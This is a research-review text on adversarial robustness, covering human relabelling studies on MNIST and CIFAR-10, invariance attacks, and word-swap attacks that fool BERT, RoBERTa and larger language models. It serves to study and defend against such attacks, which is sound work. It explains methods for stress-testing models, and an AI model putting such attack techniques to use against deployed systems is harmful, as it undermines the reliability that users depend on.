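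These intervals are very loose early in training, which can make the process unstable. CROWN-IBP adds a tighter bound that takes more computation at first, and gradually replaces it with the interval bound. At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues report a verified error of 12.96%. This means the network is correct and certified on about 87% of the test digits, if each digit's original label applies to its whole ball.

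Comparing the network's labels with people's gave very different results. The network matched people on 63% of the digits that the automated attack had altered by up to 0.4, and on 12% of the handmade digits. Unlike the scores in the classifier table, these percentages cover all the altered images, including those on which the attack failed.

The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 60%, but 63% fits the rest of the results better. A network that kept the original label on every altered digit would agree with people only on the images where the attack failed to change the label people gave. The automated attack changed that label on 37% of images, leaving 63%, and the handmade changes did so on 88%, leaving 12%. A network whose predictions hardly changed would produce roughly these figures.

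The certificate was therefore mathematically correct, and the network behaved as promised. It was the promise that people disagreed with.

Distances within the dataset also suggest that 0.4 is too large. The closest pair of differently labelled MNIST digits that Yang and colleagues found is 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.4 around the two overlap. An image halfway between them lies in both balls and would need both labels, so no classifier could be certified correct on both digits at that radius. One such pair has little effect on average accuracy, but it shows that the benchmark's own labels conflict at this radius. The human study found the same problem around most of the digits.

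### Training on both kinds of example

Rauter and colleagues tried training the ℓ∞-trained and undefended networks described above on digits altered to change their true label. They generated 500 altered digits with the automated attack, asked ten people to label them, and took the most common answer as correct. They also tried automatically assigned labels to see whether human labelling was needed.

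In the table, "sensitivity" is accuracy on 100 digits perturbed in the usual way by up to 0.3, and "invariance" is agreement with people on the 100 handmade digits.

| Training | Clean | Sensitivity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Usual adversarial training | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits with automatic labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
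| Adversarial, then altered digits with automatic labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Automatic labels did great damage, and Rauter and colleagues conclude that the attack does not determine labels correctly. This is a fair warning about using its output as training data. The attack often fails to change the true label, so always assigning the old label or always assigning the new one will mislabel many images. The objection does not affect the human study, because Jacobsen's and Tramèr's groups took their labels from people.

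Training on the two kinds of example in sequence also worked badly. Further training of the adversarially trained network on the altered digits with human labels raised its invariance score from 57.9% to 67.0%, but lowered its sensitivity score from 88.9% to 52.1%. Training on both kinds together gave an invariance score of 79.0% and a sensitivity score of 71.0%.

Whether that is the best result depends on which attack one expects. Rauter and colleagues combine the scores as

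ψ · invariance + (1 − ψ) · sensitivity,

where ψ is the share of attacks that change the true label. Joint training comes out ahead when ψ is between 0.43 and 0.898. With an even mixture, it scores 75.0% and ordinary adversarial training 73.4%, a difference too small to mean much on test sets of 100 images. Its largest lead, about 8.5 points, comes when roughly 80% of the attacks change the label.

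Joint training balanced the two mistakes better than training in sequence, but it didn't remove the conflict. Its invariance score was still below the 80.0% of the undefended network, which had never seen an altered digit in training. The scores also rose and fell during training, reaching 87% and 76% at one point. Stopping there would have produced much better results, but choosing the stopping point by its test scores would overstate the method's performance. The experiment used one small network, one dataset and only 500 altered digits, so a larger set of altered digits might help more.

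### The same conflict in text

For text, researchers also need a rule for which changes to a sentence should leave a model's output unchanged. They often limit the number of edited words or characters, or allow only replacement words with similar meanings. But changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a sentence can keep its meaning even when it is completely reworded.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether defences against one kind of change make the other kind worse. They call a model fickle if it makes sensitivity-based errors and obstinate if it makes invariance-based ones. One of their examples asks whether two questions are duplicates:

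- What's the difference between analog and digital system?
- What's the main difference between digital and analog?

The language model BERT correctly labelled two questions as duplicates. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in the first question made BERT change its answer, although the meaning was the same. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" reversed the meaning, but BERT still labelled the questions as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

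The main experiment used MNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The synonym attack could replace any number of words with synonyms and succeeded if the model changed its answer. The antonym attack, which was meant to change the true label, had a smaller budget. It could replace only one word with its opposite and succeeded if the model kept its answer.

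They then trained two language models with SAFER, a method for certified robustness that randomly swaps words for synonyms during training, and with A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Model | Training | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% |
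| BERT | SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Balanced (triplet) | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | A2T | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced (triplet) | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made both models much less fickle but more obstinate, as the results on images would suggest. The evidence of a trade-off is weaker for A2T. On MNLI, it reduced fickleness with almost no change in obstinacy. On a dataset of paired Quora questions, it also made BERT less obstinate, reducing the antonym attack's success from 44.9% to 36.3%. The trade-off seems to depend on how strongly a method enforces stability. Using another attack, which added or removed a negation such as "not", Chen and colleagues found that SAFER produced a trade-off on the Quora questions but no significant one on MNLI.

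Their own method, balanced adversarial training, gives the model an example of each kind. Let x be the original text, x_f a version with synonyms and x_o a version with an antonym. The triplet version adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

The distance d is measured between the model's internal representations of two texts. The penalty is zero when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least a margin m. In effect, the method tries to learn a distance that orders sentences by meaning, which the usual measures of edit size fail to do.

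Balanced training beat ordinary training on both attacks, whereas joint training on MNIST digits did not, but in doing so it lost much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. The test also somewhat favours balanced training, because both use the same kind of word swap. No person checked each new label, and Chen and colleagues admit that swapping a word for its opposite sometimes leaves the right answer unchanged. For example, if the question is only whether to go outdoors, the answer is the same for "the weather is great, we should go out" and "the weather is bad, we should go out". They chose tasks on which this should be rare.

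Larger language models make related mistakes. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, altered versions of 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Some edits changed the task by swapping a key word, such as "max" for "min". When the researchers ran the programs written for these edited problems on the original problems' tests, 46% passed, which suggests that those programs still solved the original task.

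Even the 54% may be too high, because the models failed about 8% to 15% of the original problems before any edit, and a program can fail the old tests without solving the new task. The figure also pools prompts with one to ten successive swaps, and failures became more common as the swaps accumulated. It could instead be too low, since some altered tasks may have kept the same correct outputs.

Part of the explanation is that the models recognised familiar problems. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the descriptive function name in the starting code with a neutral one, the share of programs passing the old tests after a word swap fell from 46% to 34%. With the descriptive name left in place, the models still passed 85% of the time after most of the problem description was removed. The paper says 90% of the prompt was removed, but its method section describes removing a tenth of the remaining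 words ten times, which would leave about 35%. The paper counts these passes as excessive robustness, which is debatable because the function name may be enough to identify the task, in which case the old answer is still correct.

Work from 2026 measures the size of an edit separately from its effect on meaning. One test in *Invariant Atoms* (2026) replaces "hunting" with "sleeping" in "Describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats." This takes five character edits, or about 0.11 of the sentence's length. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording prompts, reports a median edit distance of up to 0.52 for rewrites produced by a language model. A second language model judged that these rewrites still asked the same question. On those figures, a limit wide enough to include typical rewrites would also include the change from hunting to sleeping. Similarly, a norm ball wide enough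 to include a brighter version of a photograph can also include a version with a different object in it.

The judge in *perturber* was another model, Llama-3.3-70B, so its judgments are weaker evidence than the human labels for MNIST. It gave edits to individual words a same-meaning score of 0.74, compared with 1.00 for changes to formatting. Replacing a word with a supposed synonym evidently preserves meaning less reliably than researchers assume in many attacks on text.

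A model that misses a one-word change reversing a task can still be thrown off by a paraphrase that preserves the true label. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 language models on benchmark questions with synonyms substituted or the sentence structure rearranged, and found that their scores shifted.

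## Natural images at the standard benchmark radius

People gave many MNIST digits a new label after changes of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 photographs is 8/255, about a tenth as large. Changes this small seem to preserve the true label of most photographs, but not all. Researchers often assume that nobody can see them. For instance, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) call perturbations of this size imperceptible in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* and conclude that they do not change the true label.

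### Photographs that people relabelled

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 71% while ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. They trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. It correctly labelled 93.68% of unaltered test images, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was 73.71%, a record at the time.

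To estimate how far larger networks could go, they fitted a formula to the losses from their training runs:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. This version assumes that the synthetic images are as good as real ones. As N and D grow without limit, only E remains. The runs gave an E of 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. A second formula gave 0.52, or about 87%. Under either formula, models would still get some images wrong even with unlimited computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the images themselves caused these errors.

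AutoAttack fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people labelled the attacked version of each one, rated their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the original. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. A single low-confidence answer was not enough, because someone guessing among ten classes is right one time in ten.

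By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid because people no longer gave them their original label. For about 284 of the invalid images (39%), most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The attack had given some photographs features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals lacked. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

The benchmark counts all 727 as the network's errors. But if a photograph of a horse now looks like a dog to most people, "dog" is a reasonable answer and the benchmark's label no longer fits the image. If the picture no longer shows anything recognizable, it belongs in the garbage class and no answer is correct.

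### How the accuracy estimates work

The table shows how Bartoldson and colleagues calculate accuracies from these labels. The counts for the average person are calculated from their published percentages.

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 images left after removing invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 7,371 correct, or 73.71% | 7,371 correct, or 79.49% |
| Average person | 7,371 + 1,675 correct, or 90.46% | 7,371 + 1,574 correct, or 96.46% |

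Nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. The estimates assume that people would get all of them right too, then add the average number of correct answers on the images that people did label. The human figures are therefore closer to upper limits. If people missed 5% of those 7,371 images, for example, their overall accuracy would be 86.8% instead of 90.46%.

Invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, but the average person's error rate is 9.5% because people also mislabel some valid images. The average person got 954 images wrong, of which about 626 were invalid. The other 328 or so still passed the validity test because of other raters' answers. The average person also gave the original label to about 101 of the invalid images, or 14%, which is not far above the rate expected from guessing.

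The study had only three raters, all from the research team. They knew that the images were perturbed, and the web page showed them their scores as they worked. This probably made them better at the task than strangers would have been, so the study may understate how many images were invalid.

However, some of the images were hard to recognize before the attack. The average person labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, which Bartoldson and colleagues report was 25% lower than on the originals. Accuracy on the originals must then have been about 85% if the drop is relative, or 89% if it is in percentage points. Since people mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, the attack alone cannot explain all 727 invalid images.

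Earlier work suggests why a robust network's failures would include so many unclear photographs. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used a dataset in which many people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They score an image's uncertainty as

1 − (share choosing the assigned label) + (share choosing the most popular other label).

A picture that everyone calls a cat scores 0, while one that 55% call a cat and 40% call a dog scores 0.85. The images that the best robust networks misclassified had much higher scores than average. After accounting for this, Zhang and Evans estimated that the highest robust accuracy such networks could reach at 8/255 was well below earlier estimates. A photograph that already looks a little like a dog needs only a small change for people to call it a dog, so its label-changing radius may be less than 8/255.

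The study has another gap, which matters more for the comparison with the causal rule. Nobody checked 7,371 of the images, and some of them may also have changed class. Those would be invariance-based adversarial examples that the benchmark counts as successes. If there were 500, removing them would lower the network's accuracy on valid images only from 79.49% to 78.3%, but the number of photographs with a change of class inside the ball would be far higher than 727.

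### Why attacks on robust networks change what people see

A perturbation of size 8/255 aimed at an ordinary network usually looks like faint noise. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple classification problem that helps explain why robust networks are different.

Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all 10,000 has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

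An attacker can defeat this classifier by shifting every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. No single shift is noticeable, but together they give the average the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. Adversarial training makes the classifier use the strong feature instead, which leaves it with 95% accuracy. An attacker then has to reverse the strong feature to fool it, which takes a change of at least 1.

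Addepalli and colleagues apply this to images by treating the strong feature as what people see and the weak ones as patterns people ignore. An attack on an ordinary network can use the ignored patterns, but a robust network no longer responds to them, so the attacker has to change something people also use.

This division between features is an assumption of the model, but Tsipras and colleagues also found signs of it in real networks. When they mapped how strongly each pixel affected the loss, the maps looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for robust ones. When they attacked the networks with large perturbations, the images altered to fool robust networks often looked like members of another class, while those altered to fool ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the original.

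As networks become more robust, the attacks that still succeed are more likely to change the picture's content, so a growing share of the benchmark's remaining errors may come from invalid images.

### Experiments on human perception

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested the difference between ordinary and robust networks on people. They perturbed larger photographs (224 × 224 pixels) within an ℓ2 radius of 30, a size at which random noise does not affect how people label a photograph. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal.

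Perturbations guided by an ordinary network hardly changed people's answers, but when a robust network guided them, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When Gaziv and colleagues chose a target animal in advance, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on an especially brief glimpse.

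These perturbations were larger than the usual ones. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 12.2, while a distance of 30, spread evenly, is a change of about 20/255 per value. But the share of people choosing the intended animal had already passed 10% at a distance of about 9. People were still harder to mislead than the networks, and needed roughly twice the perturbation to be misled as often as a second robust network.

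Attacks on ordinary networks also influence people, but much more weakly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. The perturbations ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. People chose the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. People can therefore pick up the signal, but the test only asked them to compare two versions, so it doesn't show that they would relabel the photograph.

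Veerabadran and colleagues asked people whether photographs perturbed at 32/255, four times the standard radius, showed their true class or the class the attack was aiming for. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, people were wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down, which keeps its size but removes most of its effect on networks.

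Shorter viewing times make people easier to influence. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that perturbations affected people's choices even when both available answers were wrong, so the attack did more than blur the picture. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, however, found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. Much of the apparent agreement came from educated guesses based on features such as colour. This is a good reason to doubt that people and ordinary networks see alike, but it doesn't explain the results of Gaziv and colleagues, who used the same test for ordinary and robust networks and got very different outcomes.

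### Larger radii on the same scale

At 16/255, it becomes hard to predict how people will classify an image. Addepalli and colleagues show an attacked CIFAR-10 frog that looks partly like a deer, alongside other images that seem unchanged. Contrast appears to explain some of the variation, as low-contrast images changed class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones. For example, if a pale bird differs from the sky behind it by 16/255, an attacker can erase its outline by shifting the pixel values of the bird and the sky towards each other by 8/255 each.

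Evidence at 25/255 comes from *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018). One group of people saw unaltered images, another saw attacked images meant to fool only a network, and a third saw images meant to fool people as well. Tramèr and colleagues summarize the ℓ∞ result as showing that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues stress that this does not invalidate earlier adversarial examples. An attack designed only to fool a network may never find the images in the ball that would fool a person.

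At a radius of 32/255, attacks on robust networks often change an image's true class. Tsipras and colleagues used this radius on CIFAR-10 to turn images of one class smoothly into images of another, and remarked that nobody could train a network to withstand changes large enough to alter the true class. According to Tramèr and colleagues, two later defences nevertheless aimed for robustness at that radius.

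| ℓ∞ radius | Network under attack | Effect on people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 to 16/255 | Ordinary | Slight bias when comparing two versions | Veerabadran and colleagues |
| 8/255 | Robust | At least 7.3% of CIFAR-10 test images invalid | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 16/255 | Robust | Some images look partly like another class | Addepalli and colleagues |
| 25/255 | Robust | Images made to fool people reliably do so | Sharif and colleagues |
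| 32/255 | Ordinary | A few more errors, original class still dominant | Veerabadran and colleagues |
| 32/255 | Robust | Many images clearly show another class | Addepalli and colleagues |

The two rows for 32/255 show why the radius alone doesn't determine whether an attacked image is valid. Both kinds of image lie in a ball of the same size, but which kind an attacker finds depends on the network.

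The mixture also makes training difficult. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the radius for standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 81.12% to 64.93%. The network had to label an image of a frog "frog" even when the perturbation made it look partly like a deer. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar case at 8/255, where the weaker attack they used in training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the training label was still "horse".

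Addepalli and colleagues propose a training method that treats the two kinds of image differently. In one step, the attack is penalized for making the picture look different, according to a learned measure of visual similarity, and the network is trained to keep its original prediction. In the next, the attack has no such penalty, and the target is a blend of the network's predictions for the original and for a strongly attacked version. The prediction can then move towards "deer" as the picture looks more like a deer.

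The tests at 16/255 used attacks that do not rely on the network's gradients, because such attacks tend to leave the content intact. The method's accuracy was 29.56%, compared with 27.20% for the best rival, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. The gain is modest. The method also uses the network's own prediction in place of a human labelling oracle to decide when an image's content has changed (from a frog to a deer, for example), so a mistake about content can feed back into the network's training.

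### The distance between photographs of different classes

These results seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212, or 54/255, apart. Test images were no closer to training images of another class. A perturbation of 8/255 covers less than a sixth of that distance. Relative to the usual radius, the distance between classes is even larger in Restricted ImageNet, the set of animal photographs that Gaziv and colleagues used. The radius there is 0.005, and images of different classes are at least 0.180 apart, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

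Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about whole distributions, while they measured samples. They argue that images close to another class must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. This argument is reasonable for photographs people happen to take, but not for images an attacker constructs.

The distance to the nearest photograph of another class is also a poor guide to how much an attacker must change. A photograph of a deer usually differs from one of a frog in background, lighting and camera angle as well as in the animal, so much of the distance between them is a difference in style. An attacker can leave the style alone and use the whole perturbation budget on the parts of the picture that make it look like a frog.

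Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart in ℓ2. Gaziv and colleagues found that moving a photograph a distance of 30 straight towards a photograph of a target animal had no effect on people's answers, while a perturbation of the same length from a robust network made people choose that animal 60% of the time. An image of another class can evidently be much closer to the original than any other photograph in the dataset is.

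The separation makes a perfect benchmark score possible in principle. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues supports the claim that a classifier cannot achieve such a score while also agreeing with people, which is narrower than their claim that perfect robustness is impossible. To score above 92.73% on their 10,000 attacked images, a classifier would have to give the original label to at least one image that they judged invalid. To score above about 97.2%, it would also have to contradict most of the human raters on at least one image that had come to look like something else.

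## Replacing or removing content while the prediction stays

Training within a norm ball made MNIST classifiers miss more changes of class, but networks not trained to resist perturbations also miss them. An attacker who may change an image by any amount can replace the whole object without changing the network's output.

### Swapping everything except the class scores

Two of the researchers behind the MNIST attacks had already studied this in ordinary networks. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, start from the images that a network treats as identical to a given image x. They define three such sets, which they call pre-images:

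- The layer pre-image contains every image that produces the same values as x at some internal layer.
- The logit pre-image contains every image with the same class scores as x. These are the numbers, one per class, that the network converts into probabilities.
- The argmax pre-image contains every image with the same top-scoring class as x.

They define an invariance-based adversarial example as any image in one of these sets that people label differently from x. The image can be any distance from x.

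Finding such images usually takes a search, because a classifier discards information at each layer and nobody can run it backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network F, which discards nothing. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and a fixed part of the list, z_s, serves as the class scores (10 for digits, 1,000 for ImageNet). The classifier ignores the remainder, z_n. To make an attack image, they combined the scores of image A with the remainder of image B and ran the network backwards:

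x_new = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B)

The network gives x_new exactly the same scores as A, so all 1,000 class probabilities match. But on both MNIST and ImageNet, x_new looks like B.

The classifier's error on ImageNet was 29.50%, between those of two standard networks, ResNet-50 (24.70%) and ResNet-18 (30.43%). Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152, so the invertible design was not the cause. They adjusted an image in 3,000 small steps until the network's scores for it nearly matched those for a different picture.

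The function F⁻¹(z_s, z_n) produces an image from the class scores z_s and the remainder z_n. It has the same form as the causal model X = g(C, S), which produces an image from content C and style S. If the class scores captured the content, changing the remainder would change only the style, but here the remainder determined what the picture showed.

### Moving class information out of the remainder

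Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards class scores that predict the label. Once the scores do that on the training data, the network gains nothing by using further evidence about the class, so that evidence can stay in the remainder, the part of the output that the network ignores. On MNIST, a second classifier that read only the remainder identified digits slightly better than the class scores did, with a test error of 0.34% compared with 0.39%.

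Their alternative, independence cross-entropy, sets two networks against each other:

min over θ, max over φ of the average of [ −log p_θ(y | z_s) + log q_φ(y | z_n) ]

Here p_θ is the probability that the class scores give to the correct label y, and q_φ is the probability that a "nuisance classifier" gives to y using only the remainder. The first term is the usual loss. The nuisance classifier is trained to raise the second term by predicting the label from the remainder, and the main network is trained to lower it by removing from the remainder any information the nuisance classifier can use. A further term encourages the scores and the remainder to be statistically independent.

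On MNIST, the error from the class scores was 0.38%, so the new objective did not reduce accuracy. The nuisance classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.70%, and swapping remainders now changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. The classifier could still identify 72% of digits from the remainder, compared with about 10% by guessing, so the paper goes too far in describing the problem as fixed. The paper also proves that the class scores keep all the available information about the label when the data shift in certain ways, but the proof assumes that the remainder contains none.

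In a second test, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the networks a spurious feature to rely on. In one version, they added a single pixel to each training digit, in a position that revealed the class, and left it out of the test images. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture during training, and the test images paired digits and textures at random. The table shows the error on the test images.

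| Network and training | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The new objective reduced the invertible network's error by 22 and 14 percentage points. The paper highlights larger gains, apparently measured against the ResNet. The invertible network still misclassified most of the digits with shuffled textures.

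The pixel test also shows how the two kinds of mistake can have the same cause. Removing the pixel does not change the true label, so the network makes a sensitivity error if its prediction changes. It makes this error because it relied on the pixel during training and became invariant to the shape of the digit.

### Why later work added a bound

Without a limit on the perturbation, the same image can be both kinds of adversarial example. Suppose a network labels a picture of a terrier "goose". Compared with a terrier that the network labels correctly, the picture has the same true label but a different prediction, so it is a sensitivity-based example. Compared with a correctly labelled goose, it has the same prediction but a different true label, so it is an invariance-based example. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the two kinds then differ only in the choice of reference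 image.

This is why Tramèr and colleagues, who study only final labels, added the limit ε. The invertible network misclassified 29.5% of the ImageNet validation images. Without the limit, each of those images would be a successful attack on any correctly classified image of the class that the network wrongly chose.

The loophole matters much less for the 2018 experiments, which matched all the class scores. A misclassified photograph of a terrier may get the same top label as a photograph of a goose, but the two are very unlikely to match on all 1,000 scores.

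The choice of reference image also affects how to interpret *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023). Its method, which needs no invertible network, starts from a photograph of, say, a goose and moves towards another of, say, a Scottish terrier. At each step, it removes the part of the movement that would change the network's loss and applies the rest. A small correction then restores any lost confidence in "goose", and the process stops if that confidence falls too far.

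With an ordinary ResNet-50, the final image looked almost exactly like the terrier photograph, but the network still labelled it a goose with very high confidence. Relative to the terrier photograph, this is a familiar sensitivity-based adversarial example. The new finding is that confidence in "goose" also stayed high along the straight line between the goose photograph and the final image.

An adversarially trained ResNet-50 behaved similarly, although its final images sometimes contained faint traces of the starting picture. Training had made the network robust to small changes to a photograph, but its prediction evidently still stayed the same when much larger changes altered the image's class.

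### How large a confident class is

These attacks find individual images that a network wrongly assigns to a class. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the whole set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and changing the pixels to increase the network's confidence until it passed 90%.

They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples vary. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

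participation ratio = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and k if it is spread equally over k directions. The other measure, two-nearest-neighbour dimension, compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are nearly equal in a high-dimensional set. This measure gives only a lower bound here because the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension.

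CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so no set of them can have more than 3,072 dimensions. The figures below are approximate.

| Images of one class | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | 250 | At least 150 |

Across 18 networks with robust accuracy from 0% to over 70%, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower dimension, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce it. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples were unrecognizable. People could recognize a few samples from the most robust networks, including a horse, a dog and a deer from classes with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

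The gap was even wider for larger images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had ratios above 130,000, out of a maximum of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches text, gave similar results for meaningful descriptions and a string of gibberish.

Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They think it explains ordinary adversarial examples as well. If the set of images that a network confidently calls cats fills nearly all of image space, then any photograph of a dog is close to some member of it. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

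(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and the radii they chose, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. They infer that networks cannot become fully robust until their confident sets have about as few dimensions as natural photographs do.

The correlation across 18 networks is good evidence that dimension and robustness are related, but there is reason to doubt the stronger conclusion. The samples start as noise, which varies in nearly every direction. For the networks with the highest dimensions, the samples hardly had to move before the network became confident, so much of the measured dimension probably comes from the starting noise. The measured distances and dimensions are therefore not independent evidence for the theory.

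The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human figure comes from photographs in a dataset, not from every image that people would confidently call a cat. People would still see a cat in a photograph with faint grain added, and that grain can vary in all 3,072 directions.

An earlier paper with two of the same authors, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite trend. It searched random flat slices of image space for images that a network classifies confidently. If a slice needs d dimensions before it reliably contains such an image, the set of these images, or confident set, has about 3,072 − d dimensions. Networks with higher-dimensional confident sets were more robust to random noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption. Larger training sets raised the dimension, while training on randomly shuffled labels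 lowered it.

The results don't directly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks. But they chose random noise partly because earlier work had found it a useful predictor of adversarial robustness, which makes the opposite trends harder to reconcile. Averaging the predictions of several networks was an exception in their study, because it improved performance while lowering the dimension. At the least, a lower dimension is not always a sign of a better network.

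Most of the images in these sets look like noise to people, so they belong in the garbage class and don't count as invariance-based examples under Tramèr and colleagues' definition. The dimension measurements show how much a network classifies as cats, but not how many of those images actually show dogs.

### Perturbations with a minimum size

The usual attack keeps the perturbation below a limit and tries to change the prediction. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses both conditions. The altered image x′ must be more than a distance ε from x, and the network must still give the original label:

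‖x′ − x‖ > ε and f(x′) = y

The attack repeatedly changes the image to make the network more confident in y. If a step brings the image within a minimum distance of the original, the attack moves it back out to that distance. On CIFAR-10, Borji used ℓ2 distances of up to about 16, equivalent to changing every pixel value by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network kept the original label with nearly 100% confidence throughout.

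Earlier papers on this attack assumed, without testing it, that people would do worse than the network. Borji ran a pilot study in which five people labelled CIFAR-10 images and could answer "cannot tell". Some images contained random noise of the same ℓ2 size as the attack. Borji also used a second network, VGG-11, as a stand-in for people.

| ℓ2 size | People, attacked images | People, random noise | "Cannot tell", attacked images | VGG-11, attacked images |
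|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 85% | 85% | 7% | 93% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 11% | 80% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | 37% | 64% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | 83% | 48.5% |

The pilot shows that people stop recognizing the images while the network keeps its label, but not that they see a different class. It collected 35 judgments of attacked images at sizes 12 and 16. The published percentages imply that about 28 were "cannot tell", three were correct and only four named another class. This attack removes content, whereas the swaps by Jacobsen and colleagues replaced it.

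The pilot also doesn't show that the attack hides objects from people better than random noise does, because the differences between the two conditions are too small to be conclusive with so few judgments. The attack was built to produce the network's perfect score, and Borji kept only images on which the attack had succeeded.

Borji relies on VGG-11 to argue that the attack differs from noise. At size 16, VGG-11 recognized 48.5% of attacked images but only 14.5% of noisy ones. People recognized 8% of those attacked images, so VGG-11 is a poor substitute for human judges. It may be responding to patterns that the two networks share and people ignore. CLIP, also used in place of people, found attacked images easier to recognize than noisy ones on CIFAR-10 but harder on ImageNet.

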